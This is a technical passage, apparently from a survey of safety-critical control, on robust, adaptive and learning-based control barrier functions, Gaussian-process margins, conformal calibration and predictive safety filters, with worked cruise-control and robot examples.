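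*Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics* (Nguyen and Sreenath, 2020) adds a worst-case margin to both inequalities and tests the design on a simulated two-legged robot that carries an unknown load and must place its feet on stepping stones.

The margin on the soft condition is optional, but it can reduce the steady-state error. For the car, it requires an extra 0.3 m/s² of acceleration towards the set speed, however small the speed error is. Without slack, the command would jump by 0.6 m/s² whenever the speed crossed 22 m/s, and the controller could chatter. A quadratic penalty on the slack smooths out this jump. For p = 100, the car on the slope settles 0.09 m/s above the set speed with the margin and 0.60 m/s above it without.

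### When the designer knows no bound

A bound on the disturbance does not always give a bound on the error in h'. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives the example x' = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the state never leaves the safe set. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input, a state that starts at 2 grows without limit, because the disturbance is multiplied by x².

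Their remedy is a margin that grows with the strength of the input:

L_fh + L_gh u ≥ −αh + q|L_gh|²,

where q > 0 is a weight. An input disturbance of size w lowers h' by at most |L_gh|w. Completing the square shows that q|L_gh|² − |L_gh|w is never below −w²/(4q), so the set h ≥ −w²/(4qα) is invariant. The designer does not need to know w in advance, provided that the input has no limits. In the example, the input u = −x² meets this condition with q = 1 and keeps x at or below 2.25 under a disturbance of 1.

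Kolathaya and Ames call this property input-to-state safety. The invariant set grows with the disturbance and equals the original set when the disturbance is zero. The idea builds on a result of Xu and colleagues, who showed that −h acts as a Lyapunov function outside the safe set. The original set stays invariant if the disturbance is small enough and fades to zero as the state returns to the set's edge.

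*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) defends the enlarged set by arguing that enforcing the exact set can make a controller too cautious. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same construction for humanoid robots. Whether the enlargement is acceptable depends on what lies just outside the exact set. It is tolerable if it reduces headway by half a metre, but not if it lets the system go half a metre past a wall.

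### The car with weak brakes

The slope is an error in the drift f, while weak brakes are an error in g. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) calls these additive and multiplicative errors.

At 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, the program commands an acceleration of −3.33 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 80% of this, the car gets −2.67 m/s², and

h' = −10 + 1.8 × 2.67 = −5.2 m/s,

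where −4 is the limit. If the brakes stay this weak, the car breaks the headway rule after 1.4 seconds and is 0.69 m too close after 3 seconds. As the braking eases, the error shrinks with it, and the car returns to the required gap.

Now suppose the designer knows only that the brakes' effectiveness lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The command has to be enough in the worst case, so it becomes −3.33/0.8 = −4.17 m/s². If the effectiveness is really 1.2, the car brakes at 5.0 m/s², 50% harder than it needs to.

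*Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (Buch, Liao and Seiler, 2021) treats the general problem. If the effectiveness lies between 1 − θ and 1 + θ, a command in the safe direction must be 1/(1 − θ) times the nominal one. If the car may still accelerate, the worst case is a stronger response than expected, so the acceleration limit must be divided by 1 + θ. At a gap of 60 m, for example, θ = 0.2 reduces the largest allowed acceleration from 7.78 to 6.48 m/s².

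For the car at 40 m, the cost rises steeply with θ:

| Effectiveness | θ | Braking commanded | Strongest braking that may result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0 | 3.33 m/s² | 3.33 m/s² |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.17 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.67 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.8 | 16.7 m/s² | 30.0 m/s² |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | No command works | – |

At θ = 1 the brakes may do nothing, in which case h' = −10 for every braking command, and accelerating lowers it further. If θ exceeds 1, the input may push the wrong way, as in the earlier example where the sign of b was unknown.

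With several inputs, the worst-case loss is θ|u||L_gh|, which is not linear in u. The quadratic program then becomes a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve, but standard solvers can still handle it online. Buch and colleagues prove that the resulting feedback is Lipschitz for a single input and conjecture that the same holds for several.

In a simulation, a car passed an obstacle at 28 m/s and had to stay at least 3 m from its centre, with a steering error of up to 50%. Under the worst-case error, the car hit the obstacle without a safety filter and came slightly too close with an ordinary filter, but kept the required distance with the robust filter. With no steering error, filters designed for a larger θ made the car swing out farther.

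A stronger command does not help once the brakes are fully applied, so the designer has to shrink the safe set if full braking should give 2.45 m/s² but may give only 80% of that. For a car travelling at 20 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s, using b = 1.96 m/s² in the stopping-distance barrier h_F raises the required gap from 42.4 to 46.7 m. Full braking then satisfies the barrier condition as long as it gives at least 80% of the expected deceleration.

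### Worst-case bounds or running estimates

Mrdjan Jankovic's robust CBFs of 2018 subtract a fixed worst case. The system is x' = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)w, where p describes how the disturbance w enters and |w| never exceeds w̄. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, write the condition as

L_fh + L_gh u − |L_ph|w̄ ≥ −αh.

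This margin applies in full even when there is no disturbance. If the controller has an estimate ŵ of the disturbance, it can use L_phŵ in place of −|L_ph|w̄.

Jankovic and Santillo use such an estimate for robots that cross paths without communicating. Each robot computes accelerations for all the robots, compares those it computed for the others with their actual accelerations, and uses the difference as ŵ. In simulations with five robots, this policy did as well as a central controller that was given every robot's intended action.

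An estimate restores the guarantee only if its error has a bound. *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Mao et al., 2020) derives one. Its controller runs the nominal model alongside the real system and compares the predicted and measured states every T seconds. The discrepancy, divided by T, is roughly the average disturbance over the last interval. Since the disturbance can change no faster than a known rate, this estimate stays close to the current disturbance, and its error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to T. The program corrects both inequalities with the estimate and keeps a margin only for the remaining error.

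They simulated cruise control with unknown drag and a disturbance that oscillated ten times a second with an amplitude of 0.2 g (1.96 m/s²). The error bound was 2.98 m/s² for T = 10 ms, more than the amplitude itself, but 0.298 m/s² for T = 1 ms. With T = 1 ms, four controllers compared as follows:

| What the controller uses | Headway | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The true disturbance (an ideal) | Safe, with h near zero when the leader is close | Good tracking |
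| No correction | Unsafe at times | Large errors even with ample headway |
| A fixed worst-case bound | Safe, with h always far from zero | Slows down more than necessary |
| The running estimate | Safe, slightly more cautious than the ideal | Almost the same as the ideal |

The method depends on accurate measurements because dividing by T magnifies noise. At T = 1 ms, the estimate shifts by 1 m/s² if the error in the measured speed changes by 0.001 m/s between samples. The method also assumes that g is known, so its error bound does not cover weak brakes. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Wang and Xu, 2024) also replaces the worst case with a running estimate, using a disturbance observer.

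### Adapting the parameters

Sometimes the designer knows the form of the error but not the constants in it, such as a mass or the effectiveness of the brakes. The controller can then learn the constants and reuse them later, whereas a disturbance estimate soon goes out of date.

Suppose the car first brakes with a command of 3.33 m/s² and measures a deceleration of 2.67 m/s², accurate to within 0.1. This measurement puts the effectiveness between 0.77 and 0.83, and the designer already knew it was at least 0.8, so it must lie between 0.8 and 0.83. In the same situation as before, the car still commands 4.17 m/s², but the resulting deceleration can now be at most 3.46 m/s² instead of 5.0. However, the car has to brake to get this measurement, so the first braking manoeuvre needs the full margin. The narrower range also stops being valid if the brakes later overheat and fade.

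*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) adds separate margins to the CBF and CLF conditions in the quadratic program. The controller keeps an estimate of the parameters and a bound on the estimate's error, and it derives both margins from that bound. The modified CBF condition keeps the safe set invariant. If the system starts outside the set, the condition also brings it back in finite time, and the limit on the recovery time does not depend on the true parameters. The modified CLF condition makes V converge exponentially.

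*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) uses a single adaptation law for safety, stability and estimation. The law combines V with the estimation error and a logarithmic barrier term that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. As the estimate improves, the system can operate closer to the edge.

### Control without estimates or bounds

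*Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (Mehdifar, Bechlioulis and Dimarogonas, 2025) uses neither the optimization nor the estimates. It gives an explicit control law for mechanical and similar systems in which the hard and soft constraints may change over time. The law combines all the hard constraints into one function and all the soft constraints into another. When hard and soft constraints conflict, it relaxes the soft ones and keeps the hard ones. When they are compatible, it aims to meet the soft constraints within a time the designer chooses.

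The designer needs to know neither the drift nor a numerical bound on it, because the control law uses reciprocal barriers. Their push grows without limit, like 1/h, as the system nears the edge of the hard set, so it eventually outweighs any finite error. This requires an unbounded input, and Mehdifar and colleagues do not consider bounded inputs. They also assume that the direction in which the input acts is known, which rules out the case θ ≥ 1.

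### When the margin leaves no input

*Safe Unicycle Navigation Among Multiple Obstacles Under Bounded Disturbances* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of margins when several hard constraints apply at once. The simulated robot drives forwards and turns among round obstacles while an unknown disturbance moves it at up to 0.1 m/s in any direction. Each obstacle has a barrier with a worst-case margin that fades out far from the obstacle. Slack relaxes only the CLF condition.

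Their feasibility test is simple because the turning rate does not appear in any h'. Each barrier condition therefore limits only the forward speed, from above if the robot is heading towards the obstacle and from below if it is heading away. The program has a solution exactly when some speed within the robot's range meets all these limits. If the robot is moving exactly sideways to an obstacle, its speed has no effect on that barrier, so the condition must hold regardless of the input.

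The test applies to one state at a time, so it can pass at one state and fail at a later one. For example, when the robot is close to an obstacle and facing it, the barrier may require the robot to reverse, but the program sets a minimum forward speed.

Over 50 trials with random disturbances, the controller with margins never violated a safety constraint. Without margins, it violated at least one in about 30% of the trials. The disturbance also limits how precisely the robot can reach its goal. If the slack vanishes, the robot is guaranteed to end within 0.80 m of the goal, and this bound is proportional to the size of the disturbance.

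Margins can also close a gap that is wide enough for the robot. Singh and colleagues place two obstacles with their centres 1.90 m apart, each with a required clearance radius of 0.9 m, so a robot in the middle has 5 cm to spare on either side. At that midpoint, a sideways drift of 0.1 m/s can lower h at a rate of 2 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.19. With α = 1.2, the barrier condition allows a rate of only 1.2 × (0.95² − 0.9²) = 0.11. Moving away from one obstacle means moving towards the other, so no input satisfies the conditions for both obstacles.

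The centres would have to be at least 1.974 m apart. In all 50 trials with the narrower gap, the robot drove up to it and stalled. Yet a robot that drove straight through the middle at its top speed of 3 m/s would drift only about 3 cm before reaching the narrowest point. The program rules this out because it limits h' at every instant without accounting for how soon the robot will be through the gap.

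A margin can also lead the system into a state where no safe input exists. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) shows this for errors in the measured state. Take x' = x + u with h = 1 − x² and α = 1, and suppose the controller knows only that x lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The CBF condition requires a negative input at 0.6 and a positive one at −0.6, so no single input satisfies the condition at both.

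They prove that, for a single unlimited input, this cannot happen if L_gh has the same sign throughout the safe set. The car meets this condition, since braking always raises h'. For other systems, they add further barriers that keep the state in a region where the sign of L_gh does not change. This restricts the system to part of the original safe set, but a safe input exists everywhere in that part.

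## Learning the model error from data

Most of the margins in the previous section require the designer to know a bound on the model error beforehand. Data from the real system can supply this bound instead. The bound can then be smaller in states the system has visited often than in states it has never visited.

### What to learn

One option is to learn all of f and g, as *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) does while the system runs. With n state variables and m inputs, f and g have n(m + 1) entries between them. AMBER-3M, a walking robot that moves in a plane, has ten state variables and four motors, which makes 50 entries. Half of these are known because positions change at the rate of the velocities, which leaves 25 unknown functions of the robot's state.

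The quadratic program, however, uses the dynamics only through V' and h'. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, 2021) therefore learn only the errors in these two numbers, each of which has the form Δ1 + Δ2u. To measure the error in h', they divide the change in h over a short interval by the interval's length and subtract the h' that the nominal model predicts. Suppose that, for the car with weak brakes, h falls from 4 m to 3.48 m in 0.1 seconds. Then h' was about −5.2 m/s, but the model predicted −4 m/s, so the measured error is −1.2 m/s. A shorter interval magnifies measurement noise, as it does in the running disturbance estimate.

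A learned error in h' is valid only for that h. If an obstacle moves, the designer has to fit a new function, although the recorded states and inputs remain useful. A model of f and g works for any barrier, including those where the input first appears in the second derivative of h. Dhiman and colleagues also handle this case. Like Choi and colleagues, Castañeda and colleagues have to assume that V and h remain valid for the true system.

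### Gaussian process regression

Both groups use Gaussian process regression, which returns a prediction together with a standard deviation. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, y), which sets how strongly the unknown function's values at two states x and y depend on each other. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ is a length scale. Before any data arrive, the prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement z, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, changes this to a mean of kz/1.01 and a variance of 1 − k²/1.01:

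| Distance from the measurement | Predicted value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99z | 0.10 |
| 1 length scale | 0.60z | 0.80 |
| 3 length scales | 0.01z | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the nominal model and the standard deviation returns to its starting value.

The error in h' also depends on the input. Castañeda and colleagues give Δ1 and Δ2 a kernel each and combine them so that the predicted error is a constant plus a multiple of u. To separate Δ1 from Δ2, the data must contain different inputs at similar states. Suppose Δ1 and Δ2 both start with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer measures the error exactly but always applies u = 1. The measurements determine the sum Δ1 + Δ2 but not the two terms separately. The standard deviation of the predicted error is then 0.71|u − 1|, which is zero at the input already tried and grows as u moves away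 from it.

### From lines to cones

Let μ be the predicted error in h' and σ its standard deviation. The controller requires safety even if the error is β standard deviations worse than predicted:

L_f̂h + L_ĝh u + μ − βσ ≥ −αh.

The prediction μ is a constant plus a multiple of u, so it only corrects the coefficients that were there already. Write w for the corrected effect of the input, which is L_ĝh plus the predicted Δ2, and v for the room left without any input, which is L_f̂h + αh plus the predicted Δ1. For a single input, the variance of Δ1 + Δ2u is

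σ² = s1² + 2s12u + s2²u²,

where s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of Δ1 and Δ2, and s12 is their covariance. The constraint becomes

β√(s1² + 2s12u + s2²u²) ≤ v + wu.

The square root is the length of a vector whose entries are linear in u, so this is a second-order cone constraint, like the one Buch and colleagues obtained for several inputs with a fixed error bound. The constraint is nonlinear because g is uncertain. If only the drift were uncertain, s2 and s12 would be zero, the left side would be the constant βs1, and the constraint would be linear.

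The stability condition changes in the same way, with the margin on the other side. With subscripts for the two predictions, the program minimises ½|u|² + pδ² subject to

L_f̂h + L_ĝh u + μ_h − βσ_h ≥ −αh,

L_f̂V + L_ĝV u + μ_V + βσ_V ≤ −cV + δ.

Only the second row has slack, as in the ordinary program. Mestres and Cortés (2023) point out in *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty* that this again removes the stability guarantee.

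The cones add little computing time. In *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022) found that an ordinary quadratic program took 8.6 ms, a cone program with probabilistic errors 10.9 ms and one with worst-case errors 12.2 ms. Their simulated robot had to follow a path through ten environments with obstacles unknown in advance. The quadratic program, which ignored the uncertainty, kept the robot closest to the path but failed in several environments.

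### When the program has a solution

With unlimited inputs, the ordinary program has a solution wherever L_gh is not zero, but the cone program may have none, because a larger input also increases the uncertainty. For example, if a brake gain has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, a band of two standard deviations on either side runs from 0.4 to 1.6, and the car at a gap of 40 m has to command 3.33/0.4 = 8.33 m/s². With a standard deviation of 0.5, the band reaches zero and no braking command is certain to slow the car. Fixed bounds θ of 0.6 and 1 would have the same effects, but more data can narrow the learned band.

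At a gap of 46 m or more, coasting already satisfies the safety condition h' ≥ −h, so poor knowledge of the brakes does no harm.

Castañeda and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition that covers both situations. For a single input and s12 = 0, it reduces to this: the program has a solution exactly when

|w| > βs2, or v > 0 and (v/βs1)² + (w/βs2)² ≥ 1.

So either the known effect of the input on h exceeds its uncertainty, or safety must hold largely without the input. Falling somewhat short on both can still be enough. For example, if v is 80% of βs1 and w is 70% of βs2, the squares of these ratios add up to 1.13, which exceeds 1. A moderate input is then enough, even though neither coasting nor hard braking would be certain to work.

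With several inputs, the first case requires at least one input direction in which the known effect grows faster than the uncertainty. The controller can test for this before solving the program by computing the smallest eigenvalue of a small matrix. The proof assumes that the input can be made as large as necessary in that direction, which real actuators may not allow. For example, braking at 8.33 m/s² might be enough, but a car limited to 2.45 m/s² cannot do it.

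Mestres and Cortés ask when both rows hold together without slack. Suppose some input of size at most B satisfies both conditions on the true system with room to spare. Their sufficient condition for each row is

β · s_max · √(1 + B²) < half of that room,

where s_max is the largest standard deviation of any unit-length combination of Δ1 and Δ2. Only half the room is available because the prediction may be wrong by βσ, and the controller then subtracts another βσ. With β = 2, B = 2 and 1 m/s of room, s_max has to be below 0.11. If the error bound for each row fails with probability at most ε, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

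Near the goal, the stability constraint becomes harder to satisfy than the safety constraint. At distance r from the goal, the margin in V' typically shrinks like r², while an error of size e in the dynamics can change V' by an amount proportional to re. Any fixed error can therefore exceed the margin once r is small enough.

In their simulation, a planar system with one input had to avoid an obstacle of radius 2 centered at (0, 4). It started with 150 measurements near its starting point, checked a worst-case version of the condition every 0.01 seconds, and took new measurements wherever the condition failed. It needed more measurements as it approached the goal, and it ended within 0.01 of the goal from all three starting points. Each measurement gave the exact f and g at the current state, which is more information than a real robot gets, because it observes only f + gu for the input it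 is applying.

### Learning to drive a car twice as heavy as its model

Castañeda and colleagues tested their program on simulated cruise control. The model had a mass of 1,650 kg, but the true car had a mass of 3,300 kg and twice the modelled drag. A given wheel force therefore changed the speed half as fast as the controller expected. The car ahead drove at 14 m/s, the target speed was 24 m/s and the required headway was 1.8 seconds. The quadratic program built on the wrong model violated the headway constraint after about 7 seconds.

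The data from that failed run trained the first Gaussian process. Each later run used the cone program and stopped when the program had no solution. The new data then helped train the next model. The region in which the program had a solution grew with each run. After seven episodes and 189 data points, the car completed the whole run safely and drove almost exactly like a car whose controller knew the true dynamics. Solving the program took 7.4 ms on average.

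In the learning runs, the program always became infeasible before the car became unsafe. A simulation can stop there, but a real car would still be moving and would need another controller to take over. The first data also came from a run that violated the hard constraint, so the experiment shows safe driving only after learning.

### What "with high probability" assumes

The factor β comes from a theorem that assumes the true error belongs to the space of functions the kernel generates, and that the designer knows a bound on its norm in that space. The norm measures how sharply the function varies, so bounding it is a smoothness assumption, which a road that suddenly turns to ice can violate. Data alone cannot confirm the bound, because the function may vary sharply between the measured states. The theorem also requires the noise to have zero mean and a known bound.

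Under these assumptions, the error stays within βσ of the prediction for all states and all inputs in a bounded set at once, with probability at least 1 − ε. With the same probability, the bound therefore holds along whole trajectories for as long as the program has a solution.

However, the theorem's β is very large. For 189 measurements and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a β above 400 even if the information gain, which measures how much the data can reveal about the function, is only 1. A margin of 400 standard deviations would rarely leave a usable input. Setting β to 2 or 3 gives a practical controller, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

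Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort (2022), in *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints*, use a bound with much smaller constants. Its main factor is √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/ε))), where γ is the information gain. This factor equals 3.2 for γ = 1 and ε = 0.05. The full bound multiplies the factor by a constant for the noise and adds the norm bound, so the designer must still know how smooth the error is. They apply the bound to a safe set that depends on the unknown dynamics. The controller uses only the part of the set that is safe for every error within the bound, and this part grows as data arrive.

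Long and colleagues instead treat the dynamics and the barrier as random functions with a known mean and variance. The CBF condition then contains a product of two random quantities, which is not Gaussian, so they use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Satisfying the condition with probability p requires a margin of √(p/(1 − p)) standard deviations. For p = 0.95 the margin is 4.4, compared with 1.6 for a Gaussian distribution. This probability applies to each state separately, so it does not bound the probability that a trajectory becomes unsafe.

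### When the inputs cannot vary

A walking robot cannot try many inputs at the same posture, because most of them would make it fall. In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) therefore learn the error in h' as a function of the state alone, under whatever controller is running, without separating Δ1 from Δ2. After each episode they smooth the recorded h, differentiate it, fit the error, correct the CBF condition and run the new controller. The new controller applies different inputs, which changes the error, so they repeat the procedure.

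The car with 80% brakes shows why repetition can work. At a gap of 40 m, the CBF condition requires h' ≥ −4 m/s:

| Episode | Braking commanded | True h' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 m/s² | −5.20 m/s |
| 2 | 4.00 m/s² | −4.24 m/s |
| 3 | 4.13 m/s² | −4.05 m/s |

Each correction is too small because harder braking increases the error, but the shortfall shrinks by a factor of five each time. With a brake gain of b, each correction multiplies the shortfall by 1 − b, so the corrections would diverge if b were above 2 or below 0.

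Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues applied the method to AMBER-3M, which had to place its feet on stepping stones. They report safer walking in simulation and on the robot, and describe the hardware test as the first use of control barrier functions on a physical two-legged robot. The controller adds the learned correction but no margin for the remaining error, so it guarantees safety for a somewhat enlarged safe set, as with input-to-state safety.

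### Margins from held-out runs

Conformal prediction takes a margin directly from recorded errors, without a kernel. Suppose the designer runs a controller from 200 random starting states, none of them used to fit the model, and records the largest model error in each run. If the next run uses the same controller and a start drawn in the same way, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 201. The 181st smallest recorded error therefore bounds it with a probability of at least 181/201, just over 90%. Call this bound r. The safety condition becomes

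L_f̂h + L_ĝh u ≥ −αh + |∇h|r,

where |∇h| is the length of the gradient of h.

But inserting r changes the controller, and the errors were recorded with the old one. If the old controller commanded gentle braking at 1 m/s², brakes with a gain of 0.8 produced an error of only 0.2 m/s². The new margin makes the car brake harder, and at a commanded 3.33 m/s² the error is 0.67 m/s².

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which updating a safe controller makes every run unsafe. The true system is x' = −(1 + x)u, the model is x' = u, and the safe set is x ≥ 0. Runs start from states spread evenly between 0 and 1. The old controller applies u = −0.3, which moves every state away from the edge of the safe set. Over 2 seconds, the model error stays at or below 1.34 in 90% of its runs. With 1.34 as the margin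 and α = 0.5, the new controller applies u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which raises x in the model but lowers it in the true system. Every run leaves the safe set within 0.63 seconds, and the model error is at least 2.5 until it does. Because the model has the wrong sign for the input's effect, a larger margin would make x leave the safe set sooner.

Their remedy is to limit how far the controller may change before new calibration runs. Let κ bound how much the largest error in a run can grow when the margin changes by one unit. If q is the error bound recorded under the old margin r_old, the new margin has to satisfy

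r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.

For r_old = 1, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is 0.85 instead of 0.8. The designer then records new runs with this margin and repeats the calculation. The explicit update requires κ < 1, and the proof that the margin settles near a fixed value requires κ < 1/3. In the example with the wrong sign, increasing the margin from 1.34 raises the error by at least 2 per unit of margin, so the rule would not have allowed the change.

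They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs in each of 20 episodes. To make the 90% hold for the particular calibration data with 95% confidence, the rule takes the 198th smallest of the 200 errors. The table shows how often the margin covered the largest model error in a run:

| Margin | Runs covered (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 66.8% |
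| Recalibrated, no allowance for the change of controller | 87.2% |
| Recalibrated with the allowance | 99.8% |

All three versions kept every run safe, so the maze results confirm the bound on the model error but do not show that the allowance prevented any collisions. The condition assumes that the error always points in the worst direction, so it is stricter than necessary when the error does not. In a second test, on an inverted pendulum, a margin calibrated once also worked well, but the controller without a margin failed to meet the stability requirement.

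The method replaces the kernel assumptions with others. Computing κ requires limits on how fast the true dynamics can vary, and κ grows exponentially with the length of the run. The designer can estimate the underlying sensitivity from data, but the guarantee then holds with lower confidence. The guarantee covers runs of a fixed length whose starting states are drawn from the same distribution as those in the calibration data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also treat safety and stability in separate programs. Their safety theorem requires only a continuous controller that satisfies the CBF constraint, so it should extend to a program with a relaxed stability constraint if the designer computes κ for that program.

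### Collecting the data safely

All these methods need data from the real system, and the most useful data often come from inputs that the controller cannot yet certify as safe. As with the unknown sign of b, the controller can get some of this information by testing a small input far from the edge of the safe set. At 20 m/s and 60 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, the car has h = 24 m, and coasting gives h' = −10, above the allowed minimum of −24. The controller can therefore safely command 1 m/s² of braking even if the brakes don't work at all. If it can measure the deceleration to within 0.1 m/s², it learns the brake gain to within 0.1 before it needs the brakes. This works only if the gain is the same when the car is closer to the leader and brakes harder, an assumption the kernel has to encode.

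*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) gives an algorithm for this kind of cautious expansion in systems with random disturbances. The designer must supply at least one control known to keep the system safe and bring it to a region where it can be reset. From repeated runs, the algorithm estimates the probabilities that other controls will keep the system safe and bring it to the reset region, with a confidence bound on each estimate. It then tries the most uncertain control among those whose lower bounds on both probabilities meet the required thresholds. Each result can make more controls eligible, and the search stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and known bounds on the norms of the two probability functions.

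They simulated a point mass that had to stay inside a square despite random disturbances that were strongest in one part of it. After 1,000 iterations, they compared the predicted probability of safety with the true one for controls drawn from the whole range:

| Allowed risk | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

The strict settings leave most of the range unexplored. A kernel estimate falls back to zero where it has no data, so the model probably treats many safe controls as unsafe, which is the less harmful mistake. But the search may also never get past controls near the threshold to reach safe ones beyond them.

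The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, so it does not limit how many runs leave the safe region at some point, and neither do the time-averaged constraints discussed earlier. The theorem also requires many runs per control. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, this number grows as the cube of the number of iterations, so 1,000 iterations require a constant times a billion runs per control. In the simulation, Brogat-Motte and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 200 runs.

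## Using prediction to keep later steps feasible

The programs described so far choose an input for one instant only, so they can later have no solution, as happened in Zeng and colleagues' car simulation. The barrier h_F prevents this, but only because Ames and colleagues worked out the braking manoeuvre by hand. A computer can instead work out the manoeuvre while the car is driving.

### Plans that end in a safe set

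In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses the model to plan the next N inputs, applies only the first, measures the new state and plans again. N is called the horizon. The constraints apply to every state and input in the plan.

A plan can be safe for N steps and still end at full speed just short of a wall. Designers therefore require the last planned state to lie in a terminal set, in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. If such a plan exists now, another exists at the next step, because the controller can drop the input it has just applied and append one that keeps the last state in the terminal set. This property is called recursive feasibility. This reasoning depends on the system moving exactly as the model predicts.

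If the car is travelling at 20 m/s behind a leader at 10 m/s, with braking limited to 2.45 m/s² and no drag, it needs 4.1 seconds to slow to 10 m/s. A simple terminal set contains the states where the car's speed is at most 10 m/s and it has the required headway, since it can then hold its speed without the gap shrinking. With a 5-second horizon and short time steps, a plan that ends in this set exists whenever the gap is at least 42.4 m, which is also what h_F requires. With a 2-second horizon, the car can lose only 4.9 m/s, so no plan starting at 20 m/s can reach the set, however large the gap.

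A larger terminal set allows a shorter horizon. Full braking never reduces the margin h at speeds up to 14.4 m/s, so the designer can include those speeds in the terminal set, and a horizon of 2.3 seconds is then enough. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that a Lyapunov function valid near one equilibrium is enough to construct a terminal set, and that a longer horizon can make up for a small terminal set.

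### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, use such plans only as a backup. Another controller, for instance one that is still learning, proposes an input u_L. The filter then looks for a plan that minimises

|u_L − u_0|

subject to

x_(i+1) = F̂(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, …, N − 1,

all x_i and u_i within their limits, and x_N in the terminal set,

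where F̂ is the nominal model in discrete time. If some safe plan starts with u_L, the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest input from which a safe plan exists. At every time step it works as follows:

1. Look for a plan of N steps. If one exists, apply its first input.
2. If none exists, look for a plan one step shorter than the last one. The unused part of the last plan shows that there is one.
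3. If no steps of the last plan remain, the state is in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over until a plan of N steps exists again.

Steps 2 and 3 are necessary because Wabersich and Zeilinger allow terminal sets that the system may leave temporarily. Their simulated pendulum has to swing up to 180° without passing 185° or going below −60°. The terminal set contains angles within 30° of hanging straight down and speeds up to 30° per second, and the terminal controller applies no torque. A pendulum at 30° that is moving outwards at 30° per second swings to almost 31°, which is outside the terminal set but well within the angle limits.

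The filter planned 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds in total, the learned policy brought the pendulum upright without breaking a limit, but it violated the limits when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the learned model improved.

### Where stabilizability enters

If the model is wrong, the system drifts away from the plan, and the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. The filter therefore leaves room for corrections by tightening the limits along the plan. Where the real limit is a·x ≤ 1, the planned state at step i has to satisfy a·x_i ≤ 1 − ε_i, with

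ε_i = ε(1 + r + r² + … + r^(i−1)).

Here r < 1 is the factor by which feedback can shrink a deviation from the plan in one step, measured in suitable coordinates. When step i + 1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one, its limit loosens by εr^i. By that step, feedback has also shrunk the latest model error in proportion to r^i. The corrected plan therefore fits within the limits if the error was small enough compared with ε.

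This argument needs a feedback that can bring the system back to any plan the filter may choose. Wabersich and Zeilinger give a sufficient condition for one. Linearise the model at every admissible pair of state and input, which gives matrices A and B. Each pair (A, B) must be stabilizable, so that there are a gain K and positive definite matrices P and Q with

P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) = Q.

K, P and Q also have to vary continuously from point to point. Let e be the deviation from the plan, and add Ke to the planned input. The function V = eᵀPe would then fall by eᵀQe per step if P stayed the same. But P changes along the plan. If it grows by at most a factor s in one step, V becomes at most s(eᵀPe − eᵀQe) in the linearised model, so V is certain to fall if

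sQ ≥ (s − 1)P + cI for some constant c > 0.

If the feedback removes 20% of V per step, for example, P may grow by just under 25% per step. Under this condition, small deviations keep shrinking, and the true state stays in a tube around the plan. The filter never computes this feedback, but it requires that one exists and that the rate at which it reduces V is known.

This condition is stronger than stabilizability at the goal because it must hold at every admissible point. Sontag's shopping cart fails it when standing still, since no input to the linearised model can then correct a sideways error. The tracking feedback returns the system to the plan, but the plan is not guaranteed to lead to the goal.

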